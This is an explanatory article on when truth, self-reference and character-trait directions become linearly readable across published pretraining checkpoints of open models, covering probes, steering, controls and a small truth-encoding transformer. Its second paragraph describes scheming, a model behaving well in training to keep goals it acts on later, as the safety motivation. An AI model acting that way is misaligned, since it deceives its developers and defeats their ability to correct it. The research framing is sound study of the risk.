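# When truth, self-reference and character traits become linearly readable during language model pretraining

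## The question and the tools used to ask it

Some groups publish copies of a large language model saved at many points during training, and researchers use these copies to date changes inside the network. They hope to learn, among other things, whether a model comes to represent what it is before or after it acquires something like values. "What it is" covers facts such as being a language model, being in training, or having written one passage of text and not another. "Something like values" covers stable tendencies, such as flattering the user or avoiding causing harm.

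Writers on AI safety care whether a model's self-knowledge or its values form first because of scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to keep goals that it will act on later. To scheme, a model needs both goals to protect and the knowledge that it is in training. If that knowledge comes while the goals are still unsettled, a bad goal that forms later could survive, because the model's good behaviour would leave training nothing to correct. If acceptable values settle first, later self-knowledge would mostly help to preserve values that the developers wanted anyway. Several steps of this argument are open to dispute. It also concerns knowledge that a model acts on, which is more than a pattern that a researcher can find in the numbers the network computes.

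### Training stages and checkpoints

Pretraining comes first and accounts for nearly all of the training text. Developers feed the network text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it produces answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, and training reinforces the correct ones.

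In practice, pretraining and post-training are less clearly separated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that follows pretraining proper. Its data include instructions and written-out reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training. A base model taken from the end of that stage has therefore already been trained on assistant-style text, which complicates any claim that a form of self-knowledge appeared "before post-training".

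During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, mainly so that they can restart after a hardware failure. Most companies publish only the last checkpoint, but a few groups release the earlier ones too. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite built for research on training. Its models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with tools for reconstructing exactly which text had been used by any given step. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) released the checkpoints and training data of two models trained on more than four times as much text as Pythia: Amber, for English, and CrystalCoder, for English and code. The Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo 2, documented in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), and then Olmo 3. A group of Swiss institutions released the multilingual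 model described in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens for the base model | Released checkpoints | Released post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Eight, from 70M to 12B | About 300B | 154 per model: step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | None |
| Amber (2023) | 6.7B | 1.26T | 360, about 3.5B tokens apart | AmberChat (SFT), AmberSafe (DPO) |
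| OLMo 2 (2025) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T, 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | Thousands across the family | Instruct models (SFT, DPO, RLVR) |
| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T | Intermediate checkpoints for both sizes | Instruct models (SFT, then a preference method called QRPO) |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | 5.93T and 5.5T, plus 150B to 200B in later stages | All intermediate checkpoints | Instruct and Think models (SFT, DPO, RLVR); RL-Zero models (RLVR only) |

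The Apertus row describes the first release; Hack Apertus, a Swiss hackathon built around the model, already lists a version 1.5.

A step is one update of the weights. The number of tokens per step differs between suites, so tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing points in training. In a thousand steps, a Pythia model trains on 2.1 billion tokens and OLMo 2 7B on 4.2 billion. Apertus 70B trains on 8.4 billion at first and 16.8 billion later, because its developers doubled the number of tokens per step after 4.4 trillion tokens.

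A study can't date a change more precisely than the gap between the checkpoints it examines. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to learn correct word forms ("I love books" over "I love book") by about 100 million tokens. That point falls between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. Amber has only one checkpoint for every 3.5 billion tokens, so it would miss the change. Olmo 3 also has no released checkpoints from that early in training, as Shirin Abkenar and colleagues point out, so the start of the same change can't be dated there. Researchers also tend to use only some of the available checkpoints. The same study used 27 of Pythia's 154, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 17 from the pretraining of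 Olmo 3, most of them early. With so few points on a curve, one corrupted file can look like a sudden change in the model.

Walsh and colleagues made the final OLMo 2 7B by training on the last 50 billion tokens three times, in a different order each time, and averaging the three sets of weights. The published base model is therefore not a checkpoint from any single training run, so the end of the series also needs to be interpreted with some care.

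### Reading a property from activations

All these models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For every token the network carries a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own output to that vector:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + output of this layer

This running sum is called the residual stream. In Amber, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, it has 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers. Its values on a particular text are among the model's activations.

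To find out whether a property such as truth shows up in a model's internal vectors, researchers collect statements with and without the property, run them through the model and record the vector at one layer. Many use the last token's vector, since it can draw on everything before it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard ways to proceed.

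A logistic probe is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is an offset that some studies leave out. Fitting the probe means choosing θ and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over the training statements, with y equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

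−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The language model itself does not change during this fitting. Only the probe learns.

A difference-of-means direction is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones, so it points from the centre of the false group to the centre of the true group. Computing it requires no fitting. When the two groups are instead texts that express a character trait and texts that express its opposite, the direction is called a persona vector.

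A toy model with two numbers per vector shows how the two can differ. Suppose longer sentences raise both numbers, and truth raises only the first.

| Statement | Activation (x, y) | Difference-of-means score (x) | Logistic score (x − y − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| True, medium | (5, 2) | 5 | 1.5 |
| True, long | (7, 4) | 7 | 1.5 |
| False, short | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 |
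| False, medium | (2, 2) | 2 | −1.5 |
| False, long | (4, 4) | 4 | −1.5 |

The true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), which points along the first axis, so scoring by this direction amounts to reading off x. Sentence length still interferes: the long false statement scores 4 and the short true one only 3. A logistic probe can do better by subtracting the second number, which cancels the effect of length. With weights (1, −1) and an offset of −1.5 it gives each true statement a probability of 0.82 and each false one 0.18. (On data that separate this cleanly the fitted weights would grow without limit, so in practice researchers add a penalty on large weights.)

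AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The toy data contain nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The difference-of-means score orders eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the logistic score orders all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1. With a cut-off at 3.5, halfway between the two averages, the difference-of-means score misclassifies the short true statement and the long false one, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. Two studies of the same underlying change could therefore report different onset dates (the first checkpoint at which a measure passes a stated threshold) if one uses accuracy and the other uses AUROC.

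Steering runs the procedure in reverse. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations while the model generates text and looks for a change in the output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the average length of the steered model's own vectors at that layer, and c sets the strength. The scaling by μ matters for work on checkpoints. Residual-stream vectors change considerably in length over pretraining, so a push of fixed size would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. In the toy model the six vectors have an average length of about 4.2. Steering along the difference-of-means direction with c = 0.5 moves the medium false statement from (2, 2) to (4.1, 2), which both scores would now classify as true. Whether the model then treats the statement as true depends on what its later layers do with those numbers.

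### Decodable, used and disposed

Papers on this subject make three claims that are easy to confuse. For flattery, the first claim is that it is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can tell flattering replies from candid ones, above chance, on examples outside its training set. The second is that the model uses this information, meaning that the information affects the output and removing it would change what the model predicts. The third is that the model has a disposition to flatter, meaning that it flatters by default, when nobody has asked it to. A base model is trained to predict text by both flatterers and their critics, so it can represent flattery well, and use that representation to predict what a flatterer says, without any general tendency to flatter.

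Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how models learn to match verbs with their subjects, using checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They trained a second network, a crosscoder, to break down the activations of several checkpoints into one shared list of features. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its value to zero would shift the model toward the wrong verb form. A large shift means that the model was relying on the feature. In Pythia-1B, one feature that responds to compound nouns had essentially all of its effect at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, and almost none at those after 1 billion and 286 billion. A model's use of a feature can evidently be temporary, which an onset date alone would not show.

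Steering gives weaker evidence that the model uses a direction. It shows that later layers respond when a researcher pushes the activations along that direction, but the activations might never move that far without intervention.

It is even harder to tell when a model acquires a disposition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a behavioural disposition, but neither of the two quantities they track across checkpoints measures one directly. The first is the share of responses that express a trait when the prompt calls for it. The second is the steering effect, which is the trait score on neutral prompts with the vector added minus the score on the same prompts without it. This calculation subtracts out the unsteered score, which is the closest of these measures to a disposition in the ordinary sense.

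Determining whether self-knowledge or values come first therefore requires the same kind of evidence for both. If a probe detects self-reference early in pretraining, but a trait appears in default behaviour only after post-training, this does not show that self-knowledge comes first, because a probe might have detected the trait just as early.

### What a control has to rule out

A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the language model doesn't represent the property being probed. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit to a few hundred training statements isn't evidence that the model represents the property. Testing the probe on held-out examples mostly solves this problem. As a further check, researchers can shuffle the labels and refit the probe, which should reduce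 the held-out score to chance. They also need to choose the layer on separate data, because picking the best of 32 layers on the test set inflates the score and can make a property seem readable at an earlier checkpoint, where one layer scored well by chance.

Vocabulary is a more serious problem for early checkpoints. If the false statements in a dataset contain the word "never" more often than the true ones, a classifier that only counts words will beat chance. Its accuracy is the lexical floor, and only performance above that floor counts as evidence about the model. Even in a network with random weights, the residual stream carries the identity of each word, so a probe may do well before any training. Pythia's step-0 checkpoints let researchers measure this directly.

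The dataset may have other regularities that word counts don't detect. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing truthfulness, using activations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. (They used the outputs of attention heads, which are components within a layer, instead of the full residual stream.) The probe reached 82% accuracy on held-out questions from TruthfulQA but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The difference-of-means version fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better on the other datasets, at 63%. When the researchers trained probes on more than 40 datasets together, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70%. The model does seem to have some general signal for truth, but the probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had mostly learned something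 else, which could not be seen from its TruthfulQA score.

Steering needs its own controls because a large enough push in any direction will disturb the output. A random vector of the same length should change the trait less than the extracted vector does, and the text should remain coherent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran random and shuffled controls, and chose the steering strength for each model and trait to keep the text coherent.

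## A small model in which a truth direction forms after the facts are learned

Pretraining text contains falsehoods that aren't reliably labelled as false, so it isn't obvious why a probe should be able to pick out true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They built a transformer small enough to analyse by hand, trained it on artificial data and tracked a truth direction as it formed. This happened well after the model had learned the facts, and the length of the delay depended on the data.

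### Why tracking truth would help prediction

The explanation starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which says that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability, and so predict the text better.

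Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful sources by features that their texts share, such as a formal style. They tested this on small transformers trained on arithmetic equations, many of them wrong, with a token in front of each equation naming its source. A probe on the activations for an unfinished equation predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe did better when some sources were truthful about every operation than when each source was truthful about different ones. The source token gave the model a direct clue to reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all such clues, so their model could detect a falsehood only by comparing it with a stored fact.

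To check the hypothesis on real text, they used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents that labels whether each mentioned event took place. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled as certainly true or certainly false, of which 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same document are both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

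This is weaker support than it seems, because a certain-false event isn't a false statement. For *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge from the text alone whether an event happened. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The stopping is certain-false, but the sentence may be accurate. So what clusters is reports of things that didn't happen. The documents come from *MAVEN*, an earlier dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Falsehoods may well cluster on the web, but this check doesn't measure that. The training experiments don't depend on whether they do, since the researchers built the clustering into their data.

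### What a model gains by inferring the hidden bit

Each training sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each sequence the researchers draw a bit T, which equals 1 with probability ρ and is hidden from the model. If T = 1, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". If T = 0, both are random draws from the set A of all attributes, as in "France Rome Japan Lima".

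Suppose a model has memorized every correct attribute but ignores the hidden bit. Its best prediction for y′ is then

P(correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

P(any particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/|A|

where |A| is the number of attributes. When |A| is large, the first probability is close to ρ, and the average loss in bits is close to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/|A|] = H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|

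Here H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no draw with probability ρ of yes.

A model with access to T has zero loss on true sequences, because it has learned the correct attribute. On false sequences all attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log₂|A|. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log₂|A|, and the difference between the two models' average losses is H₂(ρ).

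| ρ | Bits saved on a true sequence, −log₂ ρ | Bits saved on a false sequence, −log₂(1 − ρ) | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The average saving is largest when true and false sequences are equally common. At ρ = 0.99 it is less than a tenth as large, and most of it comes from the 1% of sequences that are false.

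Although T is hidden, the model can infer it from the first pair. With 512 attributes, a random draw is correct only one time in 512, so if y matches g(x), the sequence is almost certainly true. But this comparison requires g(x), so the model can't track truth in this way until it has learned the facts. The task fixes this order but not the length of the delay.

### How a match becomes a linear signal

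For the mathematical analysis, Ravfogel and colleagues stripped the transformer down to one attention layer followed by normalization, which divides a vector by its length. Every token and every position in the sequence has its own coordinate in the vector. A further set of coordinates holds the output scores, one for each token the model might predict. Attention doesn't change during training: each token receives the plain average of contributions from itself and the tokens before it. Training adjusts only the value matrix W, which determines what those contributions are. The vector at position t is

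N( token + position + average of W·(token + position) over positions 1 to t )

where N stands for normalization. When the researchers trained this model with 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, W settled into a regular pattern:

W·(subject x) = −α₁·(x) + β₁·(output score for g(x))

W·(attribute y) = α₂·(the subject that y belongs to) − β₂·(output score for y)

All four coefficients are positive. The β₁ term is the stored fact: "France" raises the output score for "Paris". The other terms matter when the model adds the contributions of a subject and an attribute together. Here is the sum with every coefficient set to 1:

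| Pair | Contribution of the subject | Contribution of the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | −France + Paris (output) | +France − Paris (output) | 0 |
| France Rome | −France + Paris (output) | +Italy − Rome (output) | −France + Paris (output) + Italy − Rome (output) |

When the stated attribute matches the stored one, the contributions cancel, though only partly if the coefficients differ. Otherwise, all four terms remain. In general, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is 4 in this example.

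At the attribute token, the vector before normalization contains a 1 for the token, a 1 for its position and half of the sum in the table. (This omits the contributions that W makes from the positions, which cancel at this token when their coefficients are equal.) The vector's length is √2 (about 1.41) for "France Paris" and √3 (about 1.73) for "France Rome". Normalization divides each vector by its length, so the position coordinate falls from 1 to 0.71 for the true pair and to 0.58 for the false one. A linear probe can then separate the two pairs using this coordinate alone, with a cut-off at 0.64.

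Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at this token without normalization. Before normalization, each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score must then have the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

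The difference in length also improves the prediction of y′. At the second subject, "Japan", the leftover terms from a false first pair make the vector longer, so normalization shrinks the score for "Tokyo". These terms also include a positive score for "Paris", which ties with "Tokyo". A second theorem shows more generally that when W has this pattern, the correct answer scores above every other answer after a true pair and only ties for first place after a false one. The model therefore predicts the correct answer more confidently when the preceding statement agrees with its stored knowledge.

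A third theorem explains why W takes this form. In a version of the model without position coordinates, three large training steps are enough to produce it. The first step, on the prediction of y, stores the facts. The second, on the same prediction, adds the term that subtracts the subject's own coordinate. The third, on the prediction of y′, adds the attribute's contribution, which makes cancellation possible. In the actual training run, the parts of W also developed in roughly this order.

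False sequences contribute almost nothing to these three steps, so the argument still holds when ρ = 1 and the training data contain no falsehoods. In experiments, the stripped-down model's activations still separated true statements from false ones after training on true sequences only. The truth direction in that case was a by-product of storing facts in a network with normalization, and can't have come from falsehoods occurring together. The composition of the data becomes decisive only when the model can also learn where to attend.

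### Two phases of training

For their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every parameter, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and the attention weights. The model still had one layer. The data had 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Throughout training, the researchers fitted logistic probes to distinguish true sequences from false ones, using test data with equal numbers of each.

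The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences, where the first pair already indicated that the second was likely to be false. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million sequences, of which some 10,000 were false. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false sequences, which reduces its loss. The probe's success and this change in predictions need not coincide in a larger network. As in the stripped-down version, the probe worked only on activations taken after normalization.

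Ravfogel and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.5 to 1 and found that the delay before the truth direction formed was longer when ρ was higher and false sequences were rarer. The direction still formed at ρ = 0.999, where knowing the hidden bit saves an average of only 0.01 bits. They don't have a theory that predicts the exact timing, but the trend fits the entropy calculation for values of ρ above one half. The trend also makes onset dates in large models harder to interpret, because a late truth direction could mean that the concept is hard to learn or only that it rarely helped predict the training text.

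At ρ = 1 no truth direction formed, unlike in the stripped-down model. When every statement is true, the first pair doesn't help predict the second attribute and adds noise to the average. Attention quickly shifted to the second subject alone, so information about the first pair no longer reached the position where the model predicts y′. Ravfogel and colleagues show that true sequences push attention toward the second subject. Their calculation doesn't explain why a small share of false sequences prevents the shift.

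The result also depends heavily on which token the probe reads. At the end of training, Ravfogel and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57, close to chance, at the first attribute, where the statement ends. The model needs the truth signal only when it predicts the second attribute, which it does at the second subject, and with trainable attention it can compute the signal there directly. In four out of five runs with three layers, the signal instead formed at the attribute token, and the next layer copied it to the second subject. Probes of models with only 32 numbers per token stayed at chance even at the second subject.

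### From artificial tokens to sentences

The researchers repeated the training experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about, for example, where people were born or which language they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, such as the wrong language. Each training example joined two statements that were both true or both false, again with ρ = 0.99. The models were small but closer to ordinary transformers, with two attention heads and a feed-forward block in each layer.

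In every run, the models quickly memorized the facts, then a truth direction formed and their predictions on false examples became less certain. By the end of training on statements about where people work, a probe on the last layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Memorization took about the same time across relations and model sizes, but the later fall in confidence on false examples varied much more.

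In the one-layer model, however, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again. An onset date could fall in the early rise, long before the signal became stable. Each model also learned only one type of fact, so these runs don't show whether a direction learned from birthplaces would work for languages.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a large pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. They asked it to complete statements about the languages people speak, after either two true statements or two false ones. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after the false statements than after the true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. They then computed the difference-of-means direction at layer 11 and added three times that vector to the activations, which tended to raise the probability of the correct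 answer, even after false statements.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows where Llama's sensitivity to context came from. A model that had learned to continue any pattern in its prompt, including wrong answers, would also become less accurate after false statements.

### What the model leaves out

"Truth" in these experiments means agreement with the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. The correct attribute is easy to identify in the artificial data because the errors are spread evenly across the wrong attributes, so even at ρ = 0.5 it is 513 times as common as any particular wrong one. Errors in real text tend to repeat, however, and if a model's training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia more often than Canberra, the same mechanism would store Sydney as the fact and treat Canberra as false.

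*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides evidence that the pattern of errors matters. Krestnikov trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, so the model had no preference for the truth. (Another false rule, which changed only the first multiplication, left the correct solution slightly ahead.) When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs. These results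 measure predictions, not internal directions, but they suggest that training alone does little to make a model favour a fact over an equally common and consistent error.

The artificial world also has only one relation between subjects and attributes, so the model never has to distinguish France's capital from its currency, or to connect the truth of one kind of statement with the truth of another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, reports that the same large model contains some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work across only a few. A single onset date for "truth" may therefore combine several developments.

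The small model also doesn't have to reason, because it can check every statement by looking up one fact. Checking a claim about the sum of several numbers would take more steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the layer at which truth becomes linearly separable depends on whether a statement requires only recall or several steps of reasoning. That result is about layers in a finished model, but statements that take more steps to check might also become separable later in training.

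Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form, and normalization's role in it may be specific to very small networks. In Pythia-6.9B, they found no evidence that normalization creates the separation, which builds up gradually across many layers.

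## Probes for truth across the checkpoints of open language models

The small transformer formed a truth direction long after it had learned its facts, but in large open models truth becomes readable more gradually, while the models are still learning facts.

### The Pythia-6.9B series

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same delay in 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each test input was a run of four CounterFact statements, in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. The researchers took three measurements at the last statement. Memorization is the share of cases in which the model's most probable next token was the correct one. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones. The third measurement is the AUROC of a linear probe that predicts, from the activations, whether the preceding statements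 were true. Here are seven of the 15 checkpoints:

| Step | Training tokens | Memorization | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 168B | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

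Much like the probe at the second subject in the small model, this probe classifies whether the text so far has been true or false, rather than whether the last statement is true. It can combine evidence from several statements, so a probe that had to classify a single statement might do worse at the same checkpoint.

An untrained network contains no facts, so the probe should score about 0.5, but it scored 0.38 in the first row, which gives some idea of the noise. The score of 0.59 at step 3,000 is closer to chance than that, so it isn't firm evidence of a truth signal. The first score further from chance is 0.65, at step 5,000. The step at which truth counts as readable also depends on the threshold, since the probe passed 0.6 by step 5,000 but did not reach 0.8 until step 60,000. The untrained network also serves as a check on whether individual words help the probe, and here they didn't.

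Ravfogel and colleagues think these figures resemble the small model's two phases, because the entropy gap kept widening after memorization had levelled off. Between steps 80,000 and 143,000, the gap grew by 24% and memorization by only 6%. The probe scores fit this interpretation less well. By step 20,000, memorization had reached 75% of its final value, and the probe's score had risen 77% of the way from chance to its final level. The two rose together, whereas in the small model the truth direction took more than seven times as many batches to appear as memorization did.

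The researchers suggest that the rise is gradual because new facts kept appearing throughout Pythia's training, while all of the small model's facts appeared early on. If so, the smooth curve could be an average over many abrupt changes, one for each group of facts. But the resemblance to the small model may be superficial, since normalization doesn't seem to produce the truth signal in Pythia.

### An early plateau in Amber and a long improvement in Olmo 3

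A year earlier, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, had fitted probes to all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Their five datasets covered truthfulness, toxic language, privacy violations, stereotypes and text with randomly altered capital letters. They trained one probe per layer per checkpoint, or 11,520 for each dataset, on the activations at the last token. On all five datasets, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated until the end. It was highest in the middle layers, around layer 18 of 32. The first 60 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the predecessor of OLMo 2, showed a similar pattern.

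Qian and colleagues joined each of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA dataset to a candidate answer and labelled the result by whether the answer was correct. This notion of truth differs from the one in the small transformer, where the true attribute was the one that most often followed a subject. TruthfulQA concentrates on questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if a penny falling from the Empire State Building hits you. The popular answer, that it would kill you, is false. A direction that tracked only the most common claim in the training text would do badly on such questions.

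It is also unclear how much of Amber's early rise has to do with truth. The probe that Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA barely beat chance on other datasets. The Amber curve may therefore show when the model began to represent a feature specific to TruthfulQA's correct answers, such as their phrasing. Qian and colleagues did not report a lexical floor or a test on a second truth dataset.

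The direction seems to persist through later training, whatever it represents. Qian and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and used it to steer AmberChat, the finished chat model. The share of AmberChat's TruthfulQA answers that an automated judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 73%. A direction computed from AmberChat itself raised the share to 70%.

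The same study also used a measure that requires no classifier. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount that one reveals about the other. Qian and colleagues wanted to know how much a layer's activations T reveal about the input X, for which they used the first layer's activations, and how much they reveal about the label Y. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers, so they substituted the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n statements, their estimate for activations and labels is

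HSIC(T, Y) = tr(K_T H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_T is a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of statements, and K_Y is a table of how similar their labels are. The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large when statements with similar activations tend to have the same label.

In the middle and later layers, dependence on the input rose and then fell, while dependence on the label kept rising. Qian and colleagues call the rise in input dependence "fitting" and the fall "compression", terms from earlier work on smaller networks. The published checkpoints had shown only the fall, so they retrained Amber from random weights on the data that precede the first checkpoint, saving copies more often. This run showed the rise, which was largely over within about 3.5 billion tokens, before the first published checkpoint.

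The two methods disagree about what happened afterwards. Probe accuracy on TruthfulQA stopped improving early, but HSIC suggests that activations and labels became more closely related throughout pretraining. Results for a newer model favour continued improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes a series for Olmo 3 in which each truth probe had a million labelled training examples:

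| Model | Error early in pretraining | Error at the end of pretraining proper | Error in the released base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.177 (step 15,000) | 0.103 | 0.072 |

The 7B model's error fell by 30%, from 0.151 to 0.105, during midtraining, which follows pretraining and accounts for less than 2% of the model's training text. Post-training lowered the error further, however many labels the researchers used. The improvement per token was therefore not steady. The new kinds of text in midtraining may have helped, although the series doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes between the stages.

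The number of labels may explain part of the contrast with Amber. Qian and colleagues fitted probes with about 4,000 weights to statements built from only 817 questions, so noise could easily hide an improvement of a few percentage points. An apparent plateau can therefore mean either that the model has stopped changing or that the probe has too little data to detect the change.

### Exposure to particular facts

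Two models can have trained on the same number of tokens and still differ greatly in how often they have met a given fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that this frequency predicts when another kind of linear structure forms. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital or between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they asked whether a single linear formula could turn the model's vector for the subject into its vector for the answer:

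o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"). The matrix W, averaged over eight examples of the relation, describes how o changes when s changes slightly. The vector b is an offset, and β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation.

To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. Merullo and colleagues treat a relation as nearly perfectly linear if its score is above 0.9.

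They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo, they could reconstruct the exact training batches and count the co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion tokens. The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the frequency of the answer alone.

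Relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether they reached that threshold early or late in training, and relations that had passed it by the first checkpoint very likely already had a good linear formula there. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but the researchers examined only the finished model.

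A made-up example shows how much this could move an onset date. Suppose the pairs of one relation co-occur 50,000 times on average, spread evenly over 2 trillion tokens, and the pairs of another co-occur only 2,000 times. The first relation's pairs reach 1,000 co-occurrences after 40 billion tokens, and the second's after 1 trillion. The second relation would then take 25 times as many tokens to become linear in the same model, even if the two were equally easy to represent.

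Some relations remain well below the threshold. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. The finished model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the causality score was 44%. A model can evidently recall many facts without the simple linear structure that this method tests for.

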